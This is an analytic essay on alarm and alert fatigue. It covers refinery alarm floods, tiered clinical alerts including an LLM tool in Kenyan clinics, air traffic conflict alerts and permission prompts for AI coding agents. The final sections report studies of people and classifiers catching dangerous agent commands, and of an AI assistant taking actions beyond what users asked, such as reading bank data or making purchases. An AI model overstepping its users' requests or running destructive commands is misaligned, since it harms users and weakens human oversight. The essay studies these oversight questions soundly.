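The investigators counted 275 alarms in roughly the last 11 minutes before the explosion, which two operators had to deal with. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, about 25 times the rate that plant engineers now call a flood. If an operator took ten seconds to read and understand each alarm, they would need about 46 minutes to get through them all.

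Better ranking would not have solved everything. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, notes that the control system showed the stuck valve as open. No ordering of alarms could have corrected that. The screens also gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. But the summary also lists the excessive number of alarms as a reason the operators responded less effectively. One lesson the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) drew was that a plant should limit its alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor.

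### Priority inflation

The refinery's alarm ranking was of little use because 87% of the 2,040 alarms in the system had high priority, although many only gave information. This is priority inflation, in which so many alerts get the top level that it no longer helps anyone choose between them.

If the 275 alarms in the flood had the same mix of priorities as the whole system, about 239 of them were high priority, or one every three seconds. If the system had given high priority to only 5% of its alarms, there would have been about 14, or one every 47 seconds. Alarms that go off in an emergency may well be more serious than average, so 14 is probably too low. Still, two operators could have read a list several times that long.

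Priority inflation is likely when each part of a system has its own designer. A designer who ranks an alarm too low may get the blame for an accident, while ranking it too high mostly affects other people's alarms, which become harder to notice. The top level can therefore fill up even if every decision is reasonable. Limiting each priority to a fixed share of alarms works against this, because a team that wants to add a high-priority alarm has to consider which other alarm to move down.

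The number of alerts on airliners grew in a similar way. The FAA's *Aircraft Alerting Systems Standardization Study* (1981) reports a 1977 study in which Veitengruber, Boucek and Smith counted 188 alerting signals on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. The number rose from 172 on the Douglas DC-8 to 418 on the DC-10. Manufacturers also used the signals inconsistently, sometimes within their own range of aircraft, and pilots came to regard alerting systems as a nuisance. Partly in response, current rules restrict the use of red and amber on the flight deck so that pilots don't get used to seeing those colours when nothing is wrong.

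### Whether tiers change how people respond

A comparison of two teaching hospitals gives some evidence that tiering alerts by severity helps. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, examined 71,350 alerts about drugs that may be dangerous in combination. Both hospitals used the same service to detect these interactions, but only one varied the display with severity. Doctors there accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other hospital. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

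The hospital with tiers did not let doctors override the most severe alerts, which explains the 100% acceptance rate. Doctors at both hospitals could override moderately severe alerts, so the acceptance rates for those, 29% and 10%, are a more informative comparison. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as how their doctors worked or which patients they treated. Accepting an alert also doesn't necessarily help the patient, since some interactions are harmless in practice and the doctor may have had a good reason to combine the drugs.

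### AI Consult in Kenya

A language model can assign tiers to problems that nobody listed in advance. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses one in a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a supervised internship and usually work without a doctor. The tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and looks for errors.

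The first version of the system, in 2024, answered only when the officer pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers used it. In 62% of those visits, the officers changed nothing in response. About 8% of the model's answers (115) contained potentially harmful advice, and officers followed it at least partly in 67 of those cases.

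The second version runs automatically and sorts its findings into three colours. Green is a tick that means no concerns, yellow is a bell that the officer may open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, assigns the colour using written definitions and examples in its instructions. Red is for a high probability or severity of harm. The scheme has no separate measure of urgency, but the timing of the checks partly makes up for that. Penda first ran the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, which was often too late because the officer had already explained the plan. The tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the officer moves on from it.

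Penda had to adjust the tiers repeatedly. An early version had only red pop-ups, so it had no suitable way to mention moderate problems. It also had no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was still coming. In testing, the model gave too many red alerts for missing details in a patient's history. Penda relaxed that standard but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. The thresholds are in the model's written instructions, so changing one means rewriting a definition or an example.

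Korom and colleagues tested this version in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half the officers at each clinic access to the tool. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from 5,666 visits. After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't.

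At first, officers often left red alerts unresolved. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one problem still rated red, even though only one group could see the ratings. Showing the colours alone was not enough to get officers to act. Penda then coached the officers, made the alerts more reliable and showed each officer how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red rating fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

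The physicians' ratings are also a check on the model's ranking. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in visits that ended with each colour.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The ranking was informative for history, diagnosis and treatment, but gave the officer almost no information for the choice of tests. Even among treatments with a green tick, the physicians judged that a third contained an error.

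At the start of the study, 45% of visits by officers with the tool produced a red alert on the first check. This looks like priority inflation, but the physicians also found many errors, so the rate may partly reflect how common serious problems were. Some officers still complained of alert fatigue, and one asked for red alerts to appear before the others.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The ratings relied on what officers wrote, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than in the care. Visits took longer with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes, against 13.0 without it). Slightly fewer patients in the group with the tool said they still felt unwell about a week later (3.8% against 4.3%), but the difference could easily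 be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

A later randomised trial, reported in Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), examined patients' outcomes more carefully. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit. The adjusted and unadjusted results also point in opposite directions, which is a further reason to give the 23% little weight.

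The clearest improvement was again in notes and plans. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, officers had no extra incentives to use the tool. This may help explain why so many good red alerts had only a partial effect.

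Lower-tier alerts can matter too. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A clinical officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The design allowed her to leave the alert unopened, and she said she would have sent the boy home without it.

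Both studies compared the tool with no tool, so neither shows whether the three colours work better than a plain list of the same warnings. A co-author of the trial told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people. A test of the colours alone could be much smaller, because it could measure how often officers correct the serious errors, which are far more common than treatment failures. It could give every officer the same warnings and randomly show them with or without the colours.

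## Alarm fatigue

Some of the clinical officers in Kenya complained of alert fatigue, and officers often failed to act fully on red alerts that physicians considered sound. Fatigue may explain this, but people ignore alerts for many reasons, and some of the reasons are good. Alarm fatigue is narrower. It is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts that results from exposure to many of them. (Researchers tend to write "alarm fatigue" about monitors that make a noise and "alert fatigue" about messages on a screen, but the idea is the same.)

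### How to measure alarm fatigue

Researchers have no agreed way to tell whether alarm fatigue is present. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts doctors receive as a stand-in for fatigue, which doesn't measure how the alerts affect them.

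Ten of the 22 reviews reported override rates, meaning the share of alerts that people dismiss without following the recommendation. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite rates between 49% and 96% in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. High rates are not necessarily alarming, because a good doctor should override most alerts if most are useless.

Suppose two doctors each get 100 alerts, of which ten matter. One doctor reads them all, overrides the 90 useless ones and acts on the other ten. The other has stopped reading and accepts one in ten at random, so on average she overrides 81 useless alerts and nine that matter. Both have an override rate of 90%, so that rate alone can't show which doctor is missing real problems.

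To tell these doctors apart, someone, usually a clinician, has to review the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. Only three of the 22 reviews reported these judgments, which can change the explanation for the overrides. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, doctors wrongly overrode alerts about drug interactions more often than other types of alert, yet these alerts did not have the highest override rate overall. General fatigue should affect all types about equally, so the doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. In that case, making the severity of an interaction clearer might help more than showing fewer alerts.

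Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. The proposal, which they call hypothetical, still needs testing. It is clearly better than an override rate, but if a correct override counts as an appropriate response, a doctor who overrides all 100 alerts in the example scores 90%, so the measure needs a separate figure for the alerts that matter. The baseline is also a problem in hospitals that have had alerts for years, because responses may have reached their lowest point before anyone started measuring them.

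For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors didn't notice some alerts at all. They recognised others by their title or layout and dismissed them without reading the rest, which many considered efficient and did not experience as fatigue. The alerts they consistently found tiring were those that took effort to interpret. Logs of response times therefore can't show whether a doctor dismissed an alert quickly because of expertise or inattention, or responded slowly because of care or confusion. Interviews can help with this, but they miss other cases because people can't report an alert they never noticed.

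Questionnaires may also miss an effect of exposure. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses in a German university hospital and found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter, because the sample was small and the nurses who suffered most from alarms may already have cut their hours or left.

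### Four mechanisms

At least four mechanisms could make people respond less to alerts, and each calls for a different remedy.

*Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated signal, even one that is always correct. One of the Australian doctors said that people stop paying attention to an alert, whatever its colour, after it has appeared 20 times in a day. If habituation is the cause, responses to a new alert should start strong and then weaken, and a new sound or layout should restore them for a while.

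The *cry-wolf effect*, a term associated with the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, is a loss of trust after false alerts. Repetition alone should not cause it, so people are likely to keep responding to an alert that has been right 1,000 times. Distrust may spread to other alerts from the same system and may outlast the fault that caused it. Changing the alert's sound would not help much, since people would soon learn that it comes from the same unreliable system.

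*Probability matching* means people respond to roughly the share of alerts they expect to be true. If 30% of alerts are true, they respond to about 30%. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how people ignore some of the alarms from an unreliable system, and Getty and colleagues (1995) found slower responses to such alarms. People can match without being tired or annoyed. Their response rate should settle at a level that depends on the alarm's reliability and stay there until the reliability changes.

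Matching can lead to much larger losses than responding to every alert. In the earlier illustration, a missed case loses 1,000 and a needless response loses 10. If ten of 100 alerts are real, a person who responds to all of them loses 900. A person who matches that rate by responding to ten at random will, on average, catch one real case, miss nine and make nine needless responses, for a loss of 9,090. Matching does better when people can use other information to choose which alerts to respond to.

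*Overload* occurs when alerts and other tasks arrive faster than a person can deal with them. The person may then fail to respond even to an alert that is new, correct and trusted. Responses should recover as soon as the work slows down, so only chronic overload causes a lasting decline.

| Mechanism | What lowers responses | How to recognise it | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repetition of the same signal | Responses decline over time even if the alerts are correct | Fewer repeats, or a new sound or layout |
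| Cry-wolf effect | False alerts | Responses fall after false alerts, perhaps to other alerts too | Fewer false alerts, and evidence that the system has improved |
| Probability matching | A low share of real alerts | The response rate is steady and follows the share of real alerts | More accurate alerts, or a way to pick out the likely ones |
| Overload | Too many alerts or tasks at once | Responses recover when work slows down | Fewer alerts at a time, better timing or more staff |

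The cry-wolf effect and probability matching are hard to separate because both predict fewer responses when more alerts are false. A chance run of false alerts could help distinguish them, since distrust should make people respond less for a while, whereas people who have learned the long-run rate of false alerts should respond as often as before.

Misdiagnosing the cause of alarm fatigue can make things worse. If an alarm is wrong nine times in ten and staff have adjusted to that, a louder tone will mostly produce more responses to false alarms. More accurate alerts will help overloaded staff only if there are also fewer alerts or the staff have more time.

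### Hospital alarms and reminders

The most detailed count of hospital alarms is more than a decade old. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. That is about one every eight minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes from those patients alone.

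Specially trained nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The false alarm rate was 67% for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, and 95% for accelerated ventricular rhythm. All 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm made a sound, although even the correct ones were of little use because guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm in hospital.

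A few patients set off a large share of the alarms. One produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked, because the patient's heartbeats showed only faintly in the readings from several electrodes and the monitor undercounted them. Another had a persistent irregular heartbeat and set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. This patient's heart rate was usually just above the default limit of 130, which nobody had raised. Both cases suggest that a hospital could remove many alarms by adjusting the monitoring of a few patients, and that average counts are a poor guide to how many alarms a particular nurse hears.

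Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them, so their study shows that intensive care has the conditions for fatigue but not how much fatigue there is. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue but lack evidence on how strong the relationship is.

Reports of deaths are more worrying but harder to interpret. In a 2010 case that Drew and colleagues describe, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest, and nobody on the unit remembered hearing them. US regulators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from a US government patient-safety site, cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that found more than 200 deaths over five years in which staff had not responded properly to monitor alarms.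 Such cases show that patients can die when alarms are missed, but not whether the staff had stopped noticing alarms, distrusted them or were too busy. Few studies measure how much harm alarm fatigue causes.

People can also learn from colleagues to ignore alerts. PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had told the doctor to ignore the alerts. Newton and colleagues interviewed junior doctors, some of whom had watched co-workers click through alerts, which reinforced the idea that alerts were an inconvenience to skip. A new doctor could therefore ignore alerts on the first day, before exposure to them has caused any fatigue.

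### Testing overload against habituation

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two of the mechanisms, overload and habituation (which they call desensitization). They used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

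Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher.

Part of the 30% fall in the acceptance rate could be arithmetic rather than a loss of attention. The median clinician got about three reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on only a fixed number, a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 25% without changing how many reminders the clinician accepts. With a 30% fall, the number accepted drops by only about 7%. This pattern could reflect limited time or attention, which is a form of overload, or, more simply, a limited number of things worth doing in most visits.

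The study compared clinicians with each other, so differences between their patients could also explain part of the result. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, which does not fit the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between patients was responsible. The number of patients or visits per year had no clear effect, although a yearly total is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was in a particular hour.

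Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This counts against habituation to particular reminders, but six is a small sample. The clinicians were also already receiving thousands of similarly formatted reminders a year, so they may have become used to the format before the new ones were introduced.

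An earlier trial, by contrast, found a decline consistent with habituation. Embi and Leonard (2012) studied alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and Ancker and colleagues report that responses fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But recruiting for research may do little for the patient being seen, so doctors could have lost interest in the request while still noticing the alerts.

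Nurse practitioners in the New York clinics accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, but they were still more than four times as likely as doctors to accept them, after adjustment for differences in their patients and other factors. One possible reason is that they had less training in pharmacology, so the alerts gave them more new information. If so, doctors overrode some alerts because they already knew the information in them.

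The interviews in Australia support the overload explanation more clearly, although they can't measure how large the effect is. Doctors who were not usually bothered by alerts said that fatigue came in waves when work piled up, for example during ward rounds and night shifts. They complained about irrelevant and repeated alerts, but rarely about the total number. They also complained about getting several at once on top of pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages, so a hospital that counts only the alerts in its records software will underestimate the load.

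Newer monitoring technology has not removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable sensors. The effects were mostly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some projects, staff disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not cope with them. These counts do not measure the size of the effects, and many of the studies may have had no way to distinguish fatigue from a reasonable response to bad alerts.

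### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

The best evidence that false alerts don't always make people stop responding comes from air traffic control. Radar software gives a controller a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon be closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five US facilities to see whether false alerts produced a cry-wolf effect.

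Wickens and colleagues judged 47% of the alerts false, but found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Air traffic controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or take longer to respond, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert came on.

A larger study for the FAA, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), shows that a low response rate can be misleading. It used voice recordings to examine what controllers did around the time of 607 conflict alerts. At facilities that handle aircraft between airports, controllers took no recorded action for 62% of the alerts. By the standard many hospital studies use, this would look like severe fatigue.

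Much of the inaction was justified. About half of the aircraft involved had a special status, as with military flights that had arranged their paths in advance. In the wider set of alerts from these facilities, 31% lasted no longer than a single radar update (12 seconds), too short for a controller's instruction to have any effect. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert in 67% of cases. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the full sample led to an operational error, an official record of a failure to keep aircraft properly separated.

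The FAA had requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Zero errors in 1,573 alerts is still compatible with an error rate of about one in 500, so the study could easily have missed a rare effect of fatigue. Allendoerfer and colleagues warned that frequent useless alerts could desensitise controllers, but they did not test this.

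They estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts or otherwise unnecessary. This is compatible with the 47% reported by Wickens and colleagues, because an alert about a real conflict is still useless if the controller has already dealt with it. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave lower estimates, including 62% for conflict alerts between airports, the same as the share that had received no response. The rate evidently depends a good deal on how researchers decide that an alert was useless.

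### Why controllers may differ from nurses

Laboratory results differ from those of Wickens and colleagues. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As the share of false alerts rose, the pilots complied with alerts less often and did better at the tracking task, so ignoring the alerts let them give more attention to their other work.

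The most important difference is probably that controllers have another way to see the danger. They watch the aircraft on radar, and the alert appears on the same display, so they can check it at a glance. An intensive care nurse may be with another patient when an alarm sounds and have to walk to the bed to find out whether it is real. The alarm may also be the nurse's first sign of trouble.

If controllers usually notice a conflict before the alert, they may respond just as well even after losing all trust in the alerts. The air traffic field study therefore shows that frequent false alerts need not harm performance where people have a good independent view of the hazard. It is weaker evidence on whether the alerts would still work for a controller who had missed the conflict, which is when they matter most.

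Reliability also differs. Slightly more than half of the conflict alerts were real, compared with about 11% of the heart-rhythm alarms in San Francisco. Controllers may also have found the false alerts easier to understand. If two aircraft are converging and one turns away, the controller can see why the software raised an alert. An alarm for a deadly heart rhythm looks like a mistake when the patient is brushing their teeth.

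*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports a more extreme case from the upper airspace of West Africa, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. It warns of a cry-wolf effect, particularly if conflict alerts use the same sound as other alarms. There was only about one alert a day, so overload from these alerts is unlikely to explain any failure to respond. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have ignored both real alerts.

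Early sepsis predictions are more like the monitor alarm than the conflict alert, because a nurse often can't confirm them straight away. The reassuring results for air traffic controllers may therefore not apply to sepsis predictions.

### Whether remedies work

According to PSNet, the usual remedies for alarm fatigue in hospitals include removing alerts that rarely matter, tailoring alerts to the patient, ranking them by severity and interrupting people only for the most severe. PSNet also reports no consensus on which work best. A programme in US veterans' clinics combined several of these remedies with training and slightly reduced the number of alerts. However, fewer alerts are worthwhile only if staff respond better to the rest, or at least save time without missing more.

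A lower override rate can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose the pharmacists accept seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They now accept seven of 50, so the override rate falls to 86% even if their behaviour has not changed. To detect a real improvement, a study should compare responses to the remaining alerts with responses to the same kinds of alerts before the change.

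Repeated alerts are a promising place to start reducing alarm fatigue. When clinicians in New York overrode a drug alert, they also overrode 99.9% of later repeats for the same patient. Hiding those repeats would have changed very few decisions, but the software would need to show the alert again if the patient's condition changed, because hiding it then could be dangerous. When clinicians had accepted the first alert, they overrode only 58% of repeats, which is a reason to treat the two situations differently.

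A short delay can eliminate many monitor alarms. In one 16-bed cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The usual criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of the alarms were shorter, so a one-minute delay would have prevented about 5,650 of them. Delays are riskier for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, only 12 of 168 true alarms lasted 30 seconds or more, but all 12 were life-threatening, and a 30-second delay would have postponed the warning for each one.

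For air traffic control, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended a snooze function that would hide an alert but bring it back if the situation met further criteria. They also recommended making alerts more noticeable as a conflict gets more urgent. Both ideas are reasonable given the data, but the study did not test them.

Organisations may also be able to improve responses without simply removing alerts, as the Kenyan clinics did with coaching, feedback and more reliable alerts. Penda introduced all three together, so it is unclear which helped.

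The case for each of these remedies is weakest on evidence about harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes tiered alerts, required reasons for overrides and machine-learned suppression as feasible in single-site studies, but feasibility is a much lower standard than preventing injuries. A better trial would randomly assign wards to keep or change their alerts, then compare how often staff respond to real problems and how often patients are harmed. It would probably need many wards, because serious harm from a missed alert is rare.

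Developers also have a reason to keep alerts because they fear liability if a patient suffers harm that a deleted alert might have prevented. The harm from an extra alert is harder to trace because it may occur weeks later, when a doctor ignores a different alert.

More accurate AI alerts would address the cry-wolf effect and probability matching, but they could create a different problem. Newton and colleagues suggest that busy doctors might accept AI alerts automatically because the alerts are usually right, though their participants seem to have used only rule-based alerts. A doctor who clicks "accept" without reading overrides very few alerts, so the figures hospitals use to detect fatigue would look excellent. The same could happen when people approve a coding agent's prompts.

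## Permission requests from AI agents

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, because some commands can delete data or send private code to outsiders. Like other alerts, these requests make the developer stop and judge a possible harm, although the action is nearly always safe. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

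A nurse can ignore a monitor alarm, but a coding agent that asks for permission waits until the user answers. Approving the request is the quickest way to end the interruption, so users who stop paying attention will mostly approve requests without reading them.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is for a harmful command, and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. A developer who reads every request spends almost three hours for each harmful command caught. That time is well spent if the command would have erased a customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file. A developer who glances at each request for two seconds still spends about half an hour per 1,000 requests and may catch almost nothing.

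Even users who read a permission request carefully may not learn what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and counted weaknesses in users' review as a factor in 105. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not which files it will delete.

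### Approval rates and standing permissions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of requests for individual actions. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

Many users had also chosen to see fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. These included 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some point, 62% of users had switched requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell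 commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with requests off.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe commands. Developers may also reject plans more often than commands because plans more often deserve rejection. A plan sets the direction of a whole task, and a developer may reject one just to change a single step. After a developer approves a plan, most of the commands that follow should be unsurprising.

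A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The developers' most common reasons for intervening in an agent's work were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% cited risky or destructive commands. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding or poor approach that a single command often can't. The difference between the two approval rates is therefore weak evidence of fatigue, just as a high override rate among doctors is.

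The standing permissions are better evidence that people find requests a burden, but some of them may be sensible. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Experienced users may also prefer to supervise by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users both approved everything automatically and interrupted the agent more often than new users did.

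### The study of 1,053 testers

To find out whether people miss real dangers, a study needs requests known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

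The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from that.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
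| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check alongside the classifier. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%). Testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, perhaps because those commands were harder for both to recognise.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Alarm fatigue would produce such a decline, but it can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their usual work, or they may not have understood the commands.

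The codebase was also not theirs, so a deleted file would not have harmed them or an employer. Developers might be more careful with their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so it is hard to say whether 13.6% is too low or too high for ordinary work.

The decline within sessions is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who had already seen 50 requests may have worked faster, or had tasks that required more commands. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. A better test would give every tester the same 60 requests and randomly place the dangerous one near the beginning or the end.

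Anthropic was also testing a product that it wanted to make the default. It doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in this study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. "Clearly dangerous" commands may also be unusually easy for a classifier to recognize. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

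Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison doesn't depend on the artificial codebase, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

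### Independent evidence and criticism

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant permission requests don't make people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

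No independent team appears to have repeated the tester study, but one experiment suggests that people can do considerably better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI personal assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions.

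This is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, although the actions were much less dangerous. Careful review should have been easier here because the requests were in plain language, more than a third of the actions were ones to refuse, and the session took only a few minutes. The 59.6% may also understate people's attention, because someone may read a request for $12 travel insurance and still approve it because they want the insurance.

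Showing people fewer requests did not clearly help. In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. A session of 18 requests may be too short for fatigue to matter much, so the result is weak evidence about developers who see hundreds.

A third group set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went too far, people approved 67% of them, so this group blocked only about 40% of the seven such actions overall. Setting their own rules did not by itself protect people, because most of the rules only postponed the decision.

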